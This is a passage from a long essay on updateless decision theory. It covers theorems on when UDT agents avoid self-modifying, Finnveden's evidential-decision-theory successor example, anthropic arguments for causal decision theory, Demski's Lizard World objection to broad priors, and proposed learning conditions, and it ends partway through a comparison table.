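
The first theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version that chooses a complete policy in a single step. Its only substantive assumption is *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. For any policy that includes self-modification, the corresponding effective policy has the same expected utility and includes no modification, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the mugging, soldering gains the robot nothing, because the robot that solders and the robot that pretends both expect $4,950.

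Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues would count a penalty for walking east as fair, since an agent can walk another way, but not a penalty for being written in C++ rather than Python. Schwarz imagines someone who gives followers of functional decision theory a choice between bad and worse options, but gives followers of causal decision theory great options. The assumption excludes such environments but doesn't show that they are impossible.

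The three authors find the first theorem unsatisfying because one calculation picks every action at once, so the agent at one time never has to rely on itself at another. A powerful agent could not feasibly work this way. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*, under which an agent must be able to trust a later self whose actions it cannot predict in detail.

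UDT1, the original version of the theory, looks more suitable, because an agent following it picks one action at a time while uncertain about its others. But such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, as when the two numbered copies both chose A, and if it foresaw this, it would want to rewrite itself.

The second theorem avoids this problem by assumption. It requires that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, considered individually, also looks at least as good as the action the agent would take. Together with policy fairness, this implies that UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The authors say that the agent's trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

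The third theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions. Let s be a self-modifying action and ŝ its pretend version, and let a be the action that s forces after some other observation. Write V(x, y) for the expected utility, under the prior, of doing x now and y after the other observation, and V(x) for that of doing x now with the other choice left open.

- *Limited self-modification*: s changes the response to exactly one observation, which is not the one the agent is now responding to, and it can't force a further self-modification.
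- *Fine-grained fairness*: V(s) = V(ŝ, a). Forcing a is worth the same as pretending to force it and having a policy that includes a anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second choice to a maximization over pairs of actions as it would with the best pair it could name.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the action UDT1 would choose for the second observation also belongs to the best pair.
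- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it need not know which actions this leads to.

The proof shows that the best ordinary action is worth at least as much as s. By fairness, V(s) equals V(ŝ, a), which cannot exceed the value of the best pair whose first action is not a self-modification. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can expect at least this much if it picks its own action now and leaves the second to the joint maximization. By coordination, UDT1 would pick the same second action, and by the last assumption the agent will use UDT1. In the mugging, the robot can put down the soldering iron because it knows how its later self will decide, even if it has not yet worked out what the decision will be.

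This comes closer to the Vingean principle, but the authors admit that it nearly violates the principle. The agent has to know, or overestimate, how good its future action will be, even if it doesn't know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which are hard to define without contradiction. The authors call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe".

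The theorems partly answer Demski's 2024 complaint by showing that UDT is stable under stated conditions. However, they take the agent's prior as given, so an agent that doubts its prior might still want to change.

### When a later decision has different correlations

A commenter on Demski's 2024 post thought the conjecture that UDT tiles was probably false. Evidential decision theory values an action partly for what it indicates about other events, including the decisions of similar agents. Tomorrow's decision is a different event from today's and may be correlated with different things. Today's agent may therefore not want tomorrow's agent to act on correlations that today's decision does not share.

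The argument comes from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, which considers a case where Alice and Bob each build a successor that decides whether to pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Alice can build a machine that always keeps its dollar, or one that follows an updateless version of evidential decision theory and uses Alice's prior. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will build an updateless machine too, and that two such machines would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his machine will do, and nobody can observe or predict anybody else.

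If Alice builds the updateless machine, it will calculate that sending the money is worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Keeping the dollar is worth about nothing, because if it keeps its dollar, Bob's machine probably does too. So it will send the money. But from Alice's point of view, this just loses a dollar, because what she builds doesn't affect what Bob's machine does. She therefore builds the machine that keeps its dollar. If Bob reasons the same way, neither gains anything, although with two updateless machines they would have gained $9 each.

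Finnveden concludes that an agent following evidential decision theory would not turn itself into an agent that follows an updateless version of the theory. He suspects that, in general, such an agent wants a successor that benefits those whose decisions were correlated with the agent's own when it chose the successor. It would also want the successor to collect evidence about those correlations, for instance by looking up Bob's past on Wikipedia, and to act on what it finds. So the ideal successor updates on some facts but keeps judging them from the position of the agent that built it. This assumes that no one can predict anyone else. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, an updateless successor would be a much better choice.

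The commenter thought the same reasoning would make an updateless agent want to replace its later self. Demski answered that tiling always depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when something tiles. Excluding the counterexample requires assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces that action. He called this a big assumption, but the kind he expected to need, because UDT is meant for environments that respond to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it.

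Fine-grained fairness is an assumption of this kind, and Alice's case violates it. If we treat her machine as her later self, forcing it to keep its dollar is worth about $5 to her, since she expects $10 if Bob has built an updateless machine, and that machine will probably send the money. If she only pretends to force it, and it keeps its dollar by its own reasoning, then Bob's machine has probably reasoned the same way and she gets almost nothing. The third theorem requires these two values to be equal, so it does not apply to agents in Alice's position and does not refute the counterexample.

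The commenter agreed that Demski's assumption would be enough but doubted that it holds in practice. When someone decides today how to program an AI, their choice is presumably correlated mostly with the choices of other humans and other evolved species. If that AI becomes a superintelligence and faces the same decision a thousand years later, its choice is presumably correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski accepted that UDT may need to be generalized. He would already count it as a success if UDT chose a successor reasonable in the circumstances, even without the assumption.

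### Reaching the same policy by updating

An updating agent can sometimes follow the policy that was best in advance without rewriting itself or keeping to a plan. An agent that hears "tails" may still decide to pay after updating if it thinks it could be Omega's simulation. Its plan and its current judgment then agree. How widely this applies depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to the situations it might be in.

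*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right 75 percent of the time. This predictor could be tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. The agent might then be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. One rule, *thirding*, assigns each of these a probability of one third, because the expected number of agents in each position is the same. Another, *halfing*, leaves the probability of heads at one half and assigns the simulation one quarter.

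If the prize is $1,000,000, both rules lead a causal decision theorist to take one box. They disagree if the prize is only $2,500, with $1,000 in the transparent box as usual. In advance, taking one box is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and taking both is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so the best policy is to take one. A thirder reasons that taking one box gains $2,500 with probability one third, if the thirder is the simulation, and loses $1,000 with probability two thirds. The expected gain is about $167, so the thirder takes one box, as the best policy requires. A halfer puts these probabilities at one quarter and three quarters, expects to lose $125 by taking one box, and so takes both.

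The paper generalizes thirding to cases without literal simulations. Everything that responds to the agent, such as a predictor or a twin, has a *dependence function*, which gives the probabilities of that party's actions for each policy the agent might have. If this function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, the agent can model the other party exactly as something that runs a fixed number of simulations and acts on the results. If the function is only continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as desired. If it is differentiable, so that the probabilities change smoothly with the policy, some rule for dividing belief among the agent's possible positions ensures that causal decision theory always permits the ex ante optimal policy. This result also covers agents that make several different observations, but it requires the agent and everything that depends on it to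 randomize independently whenever they act.

The agent must also be willing to think it might be something quite different from what it appears to be. Suppose twins wearing different-colored shoes face a prisoner's dilemma. If each is certain that she is the twin wearing the shoes she sees, she cannot think she might be the other, and she will defect if she follows causal decision theory. If Omega predicts by reasoning about the agent without simulating it, the agent has to take seriously that it might be a figure in Omega's thoughts.

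Even where these conditions hold, the proof shows only that the best policy is among those causal decision theory permits. A policy is permitted if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in deviating once. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's decisions as running three simulations of Dorothea and following the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives herself a six in seven chance of being simulated. Her best policy in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. Causal decision theory permits this, but it also permits always defecting, because if the other simulations all defect, changing one decision can't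 alter the majority. It also permits the worst policy of all, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36.

The approach fails altogether if the agent cannot randomize independently of its simulation. In another example from the paper, the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the real agent and the simulation could each toss their own coin, the best policy would be to pick a box at random, which is worth 50 cents on average. If they always act alike, any box the agent takes will be empty, and the best policy is to take neither.

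But no belief about the simulation leads a causal decision theorist to the policy of taking neither box. If the agent thinks the simulation took neither box, each box has a one-half chance of holding $3, so it expects to get $1.50 for $1. If it thinks the simulation probably took one of the boxes, the other has an even higher expected value. The possibility that it is itself the simulation gives it no reason to abstain that outweighs this expected gain. So as long as it gives any probability to being the real agent, it pays for a box and finds it empty, while an updateless agent keeps its dollar.

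## What separates a prior reason from a good reason?

The optimality proof and the theorems about self-modification take the agent's prior as given. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers an agent whose prior gives weight to the world of lizards who reward updateful behavior. The agent later has every reason to think it is not in that world.

### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior leaves it unsure whether it will end up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards can tell what the agent would have done on Earth, and they reward it greatly if its policy there agrees with updateful decision theory. They reward it even if it acts updatefully on Earth to please them, which isn't fully updateful, because an updateful agent that knew it was on Earth would ignore the lizards. Demski points out that their offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, because the agent gives something up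 on Earth for the sake of a prize in Lizard World.

Let L be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward in dollars. Suppose that on Earth, Omega is certain to toss its fair coin and make its usual offer, and that this is the only decision where updateful and updateless agents would act differently. A policy of paying Omega earns $4,950 on average on Earth and nothing from the lizards, so it is worth (1 − L) × 4,950. A policy of refusing is worth L × R. UDT therefore refuses if

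R > (1 − L) × 4,950 / L.

If L is one half, UDT refuses once the reward exceeds $4,950. If L is 0.001, it refuses once the reward exceeds 0.999 × 4,950 / 0.001 = $4,945,050. Lowering L raises the threshold, but as long as L is above zero, a large enough reward will make UDT refuse.

The threshold also depends on how likely Omega's offer was under the agent's prior. If the prior gave only a one-in-a-million chance that Omega would approach the agent on Earth, the expected gain from a policy of paying is a million times smaller. With L at 0.001, a reward of $5 is then enough to make UDT refuse. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary page last edited in May 2026, Demski writes that UDT works well in well-defined problems that have a high probability in the prior, but Omega's offer is probably not one of them.

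People who say that UDT pays Omega usually leave such possibilities out. According to Demski, the claim assumes that a realistic agent has been alive for some time, has learned a fair amount about the world, and has enough evidence to be confident that it now faces the problem described. It also assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior would change what UDT recommends. Demski finds this last assumption implausible because we usually imagine agents starting with a very broad prior, such as the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. Such a prior gives many bizarre worlds a probability too large to neglect.

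One can defend the assumption as part of how thought experiments work. The forum post *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* asks why so many people say that UDT pays without mentioning the assumption. One reply was that a thought experiment examines a particular feature of a decision theory, so it has to exclude other situations somehow. If a broad prior favored beings who punish payment, we would just need to change the thought experiment. This is a fair defense of the usual verdict on Nesov's problem, but an agent that really has a broad prior can't set aside the parts that complicate its decision.

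### A month on Earth

Suppose L is one half and Omega arrives after the agent has spent a month on Earth. Each day, the agent observes something twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World. An agent that updates doubles its odds in favor of Earth every day. After ten days the odds are 1,024 to 1, and after thirty, more than a billion to 1.

The updateless calculation stays the same. The observations divide the Earth branches into smaller groups, but together these groups still have a prior weight of one half, and the lizards' reward depends on what the agent would do in them, including those where it is sure it is on Earth. The agent therefore can't get the reward by refusing while it is in doubt and then paying once it is sure. After a month, it still refuses if the reward is above $4,950.

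An ordinary updateful agent refuses too, but only because it knows the coin landed tails. A better comparison is an agent that updates on which world it is in but still treats the coin as 50-50. After ten days, this agent would refuse Omega only for a reward of more than 1,024 × $4,950 = $5,068,800. After thirty days, it would need about $5.3 trillion.

UDT does not respond to evidence here because the two worlds are entangled. The philosopher William MacAskill made a broader complaint in a critique of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Commenting on a draft, Demski had said that the theory is supposed to do well by expected utility under the prior for the decision problem at hand. MacAskill replied with a choice between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and has evidence that he prefers hummus,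 so it would be absurd to choose based on the prior.

A theory that selects whole policies can handle this case. Suppose the prior gives a 60 percent chance that he will prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth $10 to him and the other $6. Ordering avocado regardless of how the sandwiches taste has an expected value of 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $6 = $8.40. Ordering whichever tastes better is worth $10, so that is the best policy in advance, and under it he orders hummus once he finds that he likes it more.

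But suppose there is a 0.001 probability of a world whose lizards reward people for ordering avocado on Earth regardless of taste. The $1.60 he would lose on average by always ordering avocado then has a weight of 0.999. If the lizards' reward is above $1,598.40, under UDT he should order the sandwich he likes less. In that case MacAskill's complaint is justified, and the mistake, if it is one, comes from the probability given to the lizards' world.

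### The sacrifice on Earth

Here, UDT gives up optimal play in the subtree that begins when the agent learns it is on Earth. Before the coin toss, the best policy in that subtree is to pay Omega, which is worth $4,950 in expectation. UDT gives up that $4,950 if the lizards' reward is large enough.

The inequality from the optimality proof holds. If L is one half and the reward is $10,000, the expected loss on Earth is 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and the expected gain in Lizard World is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. If L is 0.001 and the reward is $10 million, the expected loss is $4,945.05 and the expected gain is $10,000. In both cases, the agent has a prior reason to refuse. Yet after a month on Earth, the agent is nearly certain that the lizards will never give it anything, and it has turned down a bet it would have taken had it never considered them.

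Refusing is optimal in the tails subtree, which lies inside the Earth subtree. So when a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega because of the lizards, it gives up the best policy for Earth and does what looks best after tails. To recommend paying, one has to update on being on Earth but not on how the coin landed.

*Does UDT* really *get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. If the agent updates on having met Omega, it seems to have no reason not to update on the coin too. If it doesn't update, all that matters is the best policy under its original prior, including whatever strange possibilities that prior contains. Demski's distinction between prior reasons and good reasons resolves the dilemma only if the 50 percent for heads has a justification that the 50 percent for lizards lacks.

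### What would make the reason good?

One possible answer is that the probability should describe how the situation comes about. Demski notes that a strict subjectivist about probability denies that any coin is "really fair", since a coin lands one way or the other and the odds only express someone's uncertainty. He still suggests a roughly frequentist standard. He regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence in which heads comes up about half the time, with no other pattern that someone of his limited intelligence could exploit.

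Omega's coin meets this standard. Lizard World apparently doesn't, since nobody has a record of agents being assigned to Earth or to the lizards. No-mega, the being who might be in the box, rewards people for refusing Omega. The agent's 40 percent probability that the box holds No-mega would meet the standard if the box came from a warehouse where 40 percent of the boxes contain No-mega. The agent would then have a good reason to refuse Omega even after Omega steps out.

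Demski gives some weight to the backstories in decision problems for a related reason. Writers sometimes add that people on Earth have watched Omega for a long time and have never known it to make a wrong prediction. For Demski, this detail helps explain how an agent could have come to have the right prior, though it can look as if it is only there to help readers accept the premise.

However, this standard can't just be accuracy, because after tails the most accurate probability for heads is zero, which would make refusing the best policy. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for UDT requires a normative standard beyond accuracy, and his frequentist suggestion is a sketch of one. That suggestion depends on which sequence seems natural, and it gives no guidance about events that don't belong to any obvious sequence, which include most of the bizarre worlds in a broad prior.

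Another possible answer is that a good reason rests on a weight the agent still endorses after thinking about which prior is right. This is closest to Demski's view. In his dialogue, he first considers whether departures from UDT are justified when we are uncertain about our own beliefs, then says the uncertainty is more about "which beliefs we normatively endorse". On this view, the agent could keep the 50 percent for heads because it thinks a good policy should give equal weight to both sides of a fair coin, but drop the 50 percent for lizards because it finds no comparable reason for that weight.

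This is easier to understand if we treat the probabilities in UDT as more than beliefs about what is true. In the comments on his November 2025 post *Geometric UDT*, Demski says they feel more like a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about what happens in each branch. An agent that pays Omega after tails knows the coin landed tails, but still gives weight to what happens in the heads branch. In the same sense, an agent that refuses Omega because of the lizards cares about Lizard World as much as it cares about Earth. Evidence that it is on Earth can't refute this concern, but the agent might find on reflection that it doesn't care about Lizard World that much.

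A defender of UDT can reply that if the prior expresses what the agent cares about, there is no further standard by which its reasons could be bad. In the same comments, Demski gives the example of an AI that must make either puppies or rainbows for people who have 50-50 odds on which of the two they value. Under his assumptions, the prior favors rainbows even if the people turn out to value puppies. A commenter thought that the AI should therefore always make rainbows. Demski agreed, provided that the 50-50 split is the best representation of what the people want. If the split is only their estimate of values they don't yet know, he thinks they would do better with a policy that they can show serves their true values, whatever those are. So he accepts that prior reasons are good reasons for an agent whose prior fully captures what it cares about, but he denies that the probabilities we can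 write down do this.

The disagreement then depends on whether an agent can be wrong about what weights it should use. If it can't, a defender of UDT may call the lizards' reward a good reason, and the distinction disappears. If it can, reflection might distinguish the coin case from the lizard case, but so far Demski has given no general procedure for deciding which weights to keep.

### Does the real world contain such entanglements?

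The imagined defender of UDT instead requires anyone who wants to limit the entanglements in an agent's prior to explain why reality limits them too. Otherwise, the defender says, they are "simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes, for the sake of argument, that reality does not forbid Lizard World.

*Geometric UDT* helps explain why it would be hard to argue otherwise. In that post, Demski describes hypotheses on which the value of what happens in one world depends on what the agent does in others. He calls them "nosy neighbor" hypotheses, a name he credits to a forum user called Diffractor. The dependence can come from the agent's values or from a being that simulates another world and acts on the result. The lizards' reward depends on Earth in the second way.

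Events in Lizard World could depend on what happens on Earth even if Earth isn't real there, because Lizard World only has to contain a good enough stand-in for Earth. A lizard could think through what the agent would have done, or run a detailed simulation. Demski adds that if mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics already contains a specification of both worlds somewhere, or at least a good approximation. An agent would therefore have trouble ruling out such dependence.

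The mere possibility of the lizards doesn't establish that the agent has a good reason to refuse, since an enormous number of strange worlds are possible. Requiring the other branch to actually exist would be too strict, because after tails there may be no real branch in which the coin landed heads, and the agent would then have no good reason to pay Omega. A useful standard would have to fall between possibility and existence and specify how much weight a possible but unreal branch deserves, which brings back the question of which prior is right.

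Demski suspects that a realistic version of UDT might have a limited number of entanglements without needing a special assumption. An entanglement depends on the agent's own view of the situation. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent has to regard Omega's simulation as an accurate guide to what it would do. An agent with limited computing power can hold only a finite number of such views at once, but a finite limit could still allow for the lizards.

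### Would a reasonable prior solve the problem?

Wei Dai objected in the comments on Demski's post that ordinary Bayesian agents face the same difficulty. Suppose an agent assigns a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. The agent will avoid apples all its life, even if it is updateful. Dai asked how this differs in principle from refusing Omega because of a reward in another branch. If such gods have a low probability under a reasonable prior, that prior should solve both problems.

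Some numbers show how close the parallel is. Suppose a lifetime of apples is worth $5,000 to the agent, and it assigns a probability of 0.001 to a God who would give it a reward worth $10 million for avoiding them. Avoiding apples then has an expected reward of $10,000, which is more than the apples are worth. Since this God leaves no trace before the agent dies, nothing the agent sees will change the 0.001, and it will keep turning down apples for the same reason until the end of its life.

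Demski replied that UDT has both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to fix. He listed three remedies available to an updateful agent.

- *Evidence*: each hypothesis about heaven or hell implies how likely various observations are, so the agent can raise or lower its probability as it learns more.
- *Simplicity*: a prior that favors simple hypotheses should either assign these likelihoods sensibly, so that the agent takes heaven or hell seriously only when it has good reason to, or give such hypotheses little weight to begin with because they take longer to describe.
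- *Feedback*: people can correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are, and so teach it to have sensible expectations.

He argued that none of these would help UDT with the lizards. Evidence of being on Earth doesn't change the updateless calculation. Feedback the agent receives on Earth doesn't change the prior weight of Lizard World either.

Simplicity is a more complicated case. A Solomonoff-style prior roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit needed to describe it. No-mega, for instance, responds to what people would do if they met Omega, so a description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer. If this takes 100 additional bits, No-mega gets about 1/2^100 of Omega's weight. The lizards don't need such a specific description. Demski notes that they might reward behavior in many worlds, in which case the hypothesis wouldn't have to single out Earth.

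On the other side, he mentions that if an agent's utility has an upper limit, lizards who respond to behavior in many worlds have to divide a limited reward among those worlds. The share that depends on Earth could then be very small, which would be as reassuring as a low prior probability. But the lizards could get around this by rewarding only agents that refuse counterfactual muggings in every other world, so that a single payment on Earth would forfeit the whole reward. A simplicity prior may therefore reduce the lizards' influence, but not necessarily by enough.

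The remedies don't work perfectly for updateful agents either. Dai's God never intervenes, so evidence can't lower the probability that this God exists, and the agent has to rely on simplicity or feedback. Demski also warns that a simplicity prior may be vulnerable if some of its hypotheses contain agents that run simulations to manipulate whoever uses the prior.

Still, Dai's God rewards people who live on Earth, and the agent's observations are consistent with its being one of them. The lizards reward only an agent in Lizard World, which the agent's observations have practically excluded. An updateful agent's choices depend only on possibilities it has not ruled out, but a UDT agent's choices can also depend on ones it has ruled out. UDT therefore needs a prior that is reasonable about many more possibilities, including ones the agent will have overwhelming evidence against.

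Dai is right that a good enough prior would solve both problems. An agent that trusts its prior on reflection has no reason to regret what it gives up for the lizards, if it gives up anything. Dai also said he wasn't sure priors are subjective. He said working out what they should be is part of the overall project of philosophy, and he therefore thought Demski's examples had more to do with philosophy than with learning. Demski agreed that the philosophical problems are very close to the ones he had in mind. Neither claims the project is finished, so for now an agent might have to start with a prior it can't fully defend.

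### Could opposing lizards cancel out?

Demski says that UDT with a broad prior will probably fail to learn because something in the prior will make it obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards". A commenter on his post replied that this doesn't necessarily follow, because lizards that reward an action work against lizards that punish it. Lizards can systematically influence UDT only if the prior gives more weight to one side.

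*Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* contains a similar point, in a remark that other commenters credit to someone named Paul. On this account, an agent with a broad prior would pay Omega because beings like Omega are more likely to exist than beings who reward the opposite behavior. The agent's decision depends on the balance between the two.

The rewards would balance exactly if the prior gave every being the same weight as a counterpart that swaps the rewards for paying and refusing. But when the rewards are large, a slight difference in weight is enough to change the result. Suppose one kind of lizard, with probability 0.001, gives $100 million to agents that would refuse Omega on Earth, and a second kind, with probability 0.0009, gives the same amount to agents that would pay. Refusing gains a net 0.0001 × $100 million = $10,000 from the lizards, while paying gains 0.9981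 × $4,950, or about $4,941, in the Earth branches. UDT therefore refuses, even though the second kind of lizard cancels nine tenths of the first kind's influence.

If the probabilities are reversed, the lizards make UDT too willing to pay. UDT would pay even if Omega offered only $50 on heads, because it expects to gain $10,000 from the lizards. In both cases, the agent's decision depends little on the terms of the offer it faces.

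Demski admitted that he had overstated his point, though he still thought it improbable that everything would cancel out. His weaker claim was that if UDT starts with a broad prior that nobody designed with this concern in mind, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities, delusional from our perspective, influence its actions more than information about its own branch does.

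The weaker claim allows for cancellation in some decisions and doesn't depend on which kind of lizard has more weight. It is still a judgment about what broad priors contain, and Demski doesn't derive it from any particular prior. The commenter who raised the cancellation objection likewise gave no reason to expect the two sides to be evenly matched. *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* questions whether we know nearly enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior, and treats this as a reason to doubt the theory's usefulness.

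## Can an updateless agent learn which world it is in?

After a month on Earth, a UDT agent may still refuse Omega for the sake of the lizards, even though the agent is nearly certain that they will never reward it. The evidence about its location doesn't change its answer to Omega, but the agent has still learned where it is in the ordinary sense. If someone offered it a bet on its location, and the lizards didn't care about such bets, it would bet on Earth, because the best policy in advance is to bet on whichever world the evidence favors.

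### Deciding in advance what to respond to

In a forum post, the researcher Martín Soto described an updateless agent as scared to learn more. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent has no reason to avoid information, except when some perverse agent punishes it for having learned something, even though doing so leaves the punisher worse off.

Soto agreed, and said he had perhaps unfairly caricatured the updateless agent. Such an agent can take in any information, but it uses its prior to decide which of its actions will depend on which information. It can even adopt an updateful policy, but it can't later change its mind about which updateful policy is best.

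For Soto, the open question is which actions should depend on which information. If an agent responds to what it learns, it does better in some situations, but others can exploit the response. He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each want the other to give way. Suppose a player who insists while the other yields gains 10, a player who yields gets nothing, and both lose 50 if both insist. The opponent insists no matter what with probability s, and otherwise predicts the agent's policy and plays the best reply to it. If the agent's policy is to watch the opponent and yield to one who insists, an opponent who predicts this will insist, so the agent always gets nothing. If the agent's policy is to insist whatever it sees, its value is

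10(1 − s) − 50s = 10 − 60s,

which is positive when s is below 1/6.

An agent that starts with s at 0.1 will therefore ignore what its opponent does, while one that starts with s at 0.3 will respond to it. If two agents that start at 0.1 meet, both insist and each loses 50, although each followed the best policy by its own prior. Soto concludes that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, when to let its actions depend on information. He also doesn't think an agent can escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is just being updateless.

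### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with an endless version of counterfactual mugging. Omega says a coin landed tails and asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the agent's behavior after tails and paid $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent gave up $100.

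Each payment adds the usual $4,950 to the policy's value. Demski assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the agent, but that the agent discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite. Discounting shrinks a week's gain and its loss by the same factor, so paying is still better in every week. A policy of paying in only some weeks is worth more than never paying but less than always paying, so UDT pays forever.

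Demski expects many readers to grow uneasy about this. In the first few weeks, the possibility of heads may still feel very real. By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 and may feel foolish for spending so much on a heads outcome that never happened. Demski thinks the unease may be stronger if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

Several readers did not share the intuition. Wei Dai said that UDT's behavior in the repeated mugging seemed fine to him. Another reader assumed he would live for 50 more years and still liked the bet. At one payment a week, he would lose $260,000 on tails and gain $26 million on heads. His only reservations were that such offers are hard to believe and that he would doubt the honesty of anyone who didn't mention the later payments at the start. A third reader compared the case to a single visit from Omega asking for a recurring payment. A fourth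 asked what repetition adds that higher stakes would not, since the agent learns nothing relevant from week to week.

The fourth reader's point is hard to answer. The agent has all its evidence about the coin in week 1, so if refusing is right in week 100, it was already right at the first request. Repeating the mugging makes what the agent loses by being updateless more vivid, but the agent doesn't gradually discover anything. Demski later said that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and that he finds Lizard World more motivating. In Lizard World, evidence does build up, but a UDT agent still doesn't act on it.

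### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what problem it faces, but that such a prior is likely to contain possibilities, such as the lizards, that can keep UDT from acting on what it has learned. His argument doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the hundredth payment. Because of this problem, he proposes two conditions that an agent capable of learning might meet.

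The agent's stage-0 beliefs are its prior. Its stage-n beliefs are the probabilities it would have if it updated the prior on everything it has observed up to stage n.

- *Learning-UDT*: for every stage n, there is a time T(n) after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility by its stage-n beliefs.
- *Eventual Learning*: at every time t, the agent follows UDT with its stage-f(t) beliefs in place of the prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without bound.

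One reader who misunderstood Learning-UDT asked why an agent couldn't act on its prior for a while and then switch permanently to other beliefs. Demski replied that every decision from T(n) onward has to be optimal by the stage-n beliefs, so acting on them once or for some period isn't enough. A decision made late enough therefore has to be optimal by the stage-0, stage-1 and stage-2 beliefs all at once. Since the stage-0 beliefs are the prior, the agent must eventually behave as ordinary UDT would.

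An updateless agent can learn which world it is in only if the policies that are best at different stages come to agree. In a separable problem, which has no entanglements, they agree from the start. In an entangled problem, they can come to agree if the entanglement ends. Suppose Omega uses the same coin toss for ten weeks and then leaves. During those weeks, the stage-0 beliefs favor paying, and the stage-1 beliefs, which include that the coin landed tails, favor refusing. After week 10, the policies agree because there are no more payments to decide on.

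If Omega keeps returning forever, paying every week is best by the agent's stage-0 beliefs, while refusing every week is best by its stage-1 beliefs. This disagreement is permanent, so no agent with this prior can satisfy Learning-UDT in the repeated mugging.

Eventual Learning is weaker than Learning-UDT, since an agent that satisfies Learning-UDT also satisfies Eventual Learning, apart from its behavior before T(0). We can choose the times T(n) to increase with n and let f(t) be the latest stage whose time has passed. Every decision at time t is then optimal by the stage-f(t) beliefs, and f(t) grows without bound because each T(n) eventually arrives. The converse fails because Eventual Learning lets an agent stop acting on its prior. Demski says that an agent satisfies Learning-UDT if it satisfies Eventual Learning and follows UDT with its original prior, but the same decisions must also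 be optimal by the beliefs at the stages in between.

Neither Eventual Learning nor Learning-UDT specifies how fast the agent should learn. In a footnote, Demski writes that a completely updateful agent would count as Learning-UDT. This conflicts with his reply to the reader. If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, a completely updateful agent refuses to pay after every tails, even though paying is always best by its stage-0 beliefs. The footnote fits Eventual Learning, which allows f(t) = t. Demski has a slower rate in mind, and wants a guarantee that an agent facing fresh coins eventually learns to pay.

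In an earlier forum discussion of counterfactual mugging, one participant argued for judging agents by their long-run behavior. He said that an agent facing a single decision with no chance to learn beforehand could reasonably do anything. He therefore considered refusing a limited number of muggings no more irrational than any other mistake made while learning, but refusing them forever a failure. His opponent replied that agents can also learn from trustworthy reports about others who met Omega, so they needn't face the problem repeatedly themselves. The first participant agreed, but still thought repeated problems were the easiest setting in which to study how an agent learns what it faces.

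Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can easily refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and that people who apply UDT to decision problems tacitly assume the agent has learned. He doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a norm of rationality.

### A lag of ten weeks

The simplest way to satisfy Eventual Learning without being completely updateful is to use old beliefs. Suppose an agent always decides by the beliefs it had ten weeks earlier, or by its prior if it started less than ten weeks ago. Omega reveals tails in week 1 and asks for money that week and every week afterwards. From week 1 to week 10, the agent uses its beliefs from before the toss, so it pays. In week 11 it uses its beliefs from week 1, which include tails, and it stops for good. Without discounting, its behavior is worth

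0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $49,500

in advance. If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent's ten-week-old beliefs never include the latest result, so it always pays.

The following figures cover 50 years, or 2,600 weekly requests, again without discounting. With a new coin flip each week, Omega pays whenever the coin lands heads if the agent would have paid that week on tails.

| Agent | Cost if the single toss lands tails | Gain if it lands heads | Value in advance, single toss | Value in advance, fresh coins |
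|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ten-week lag | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 | $12,870,000 |
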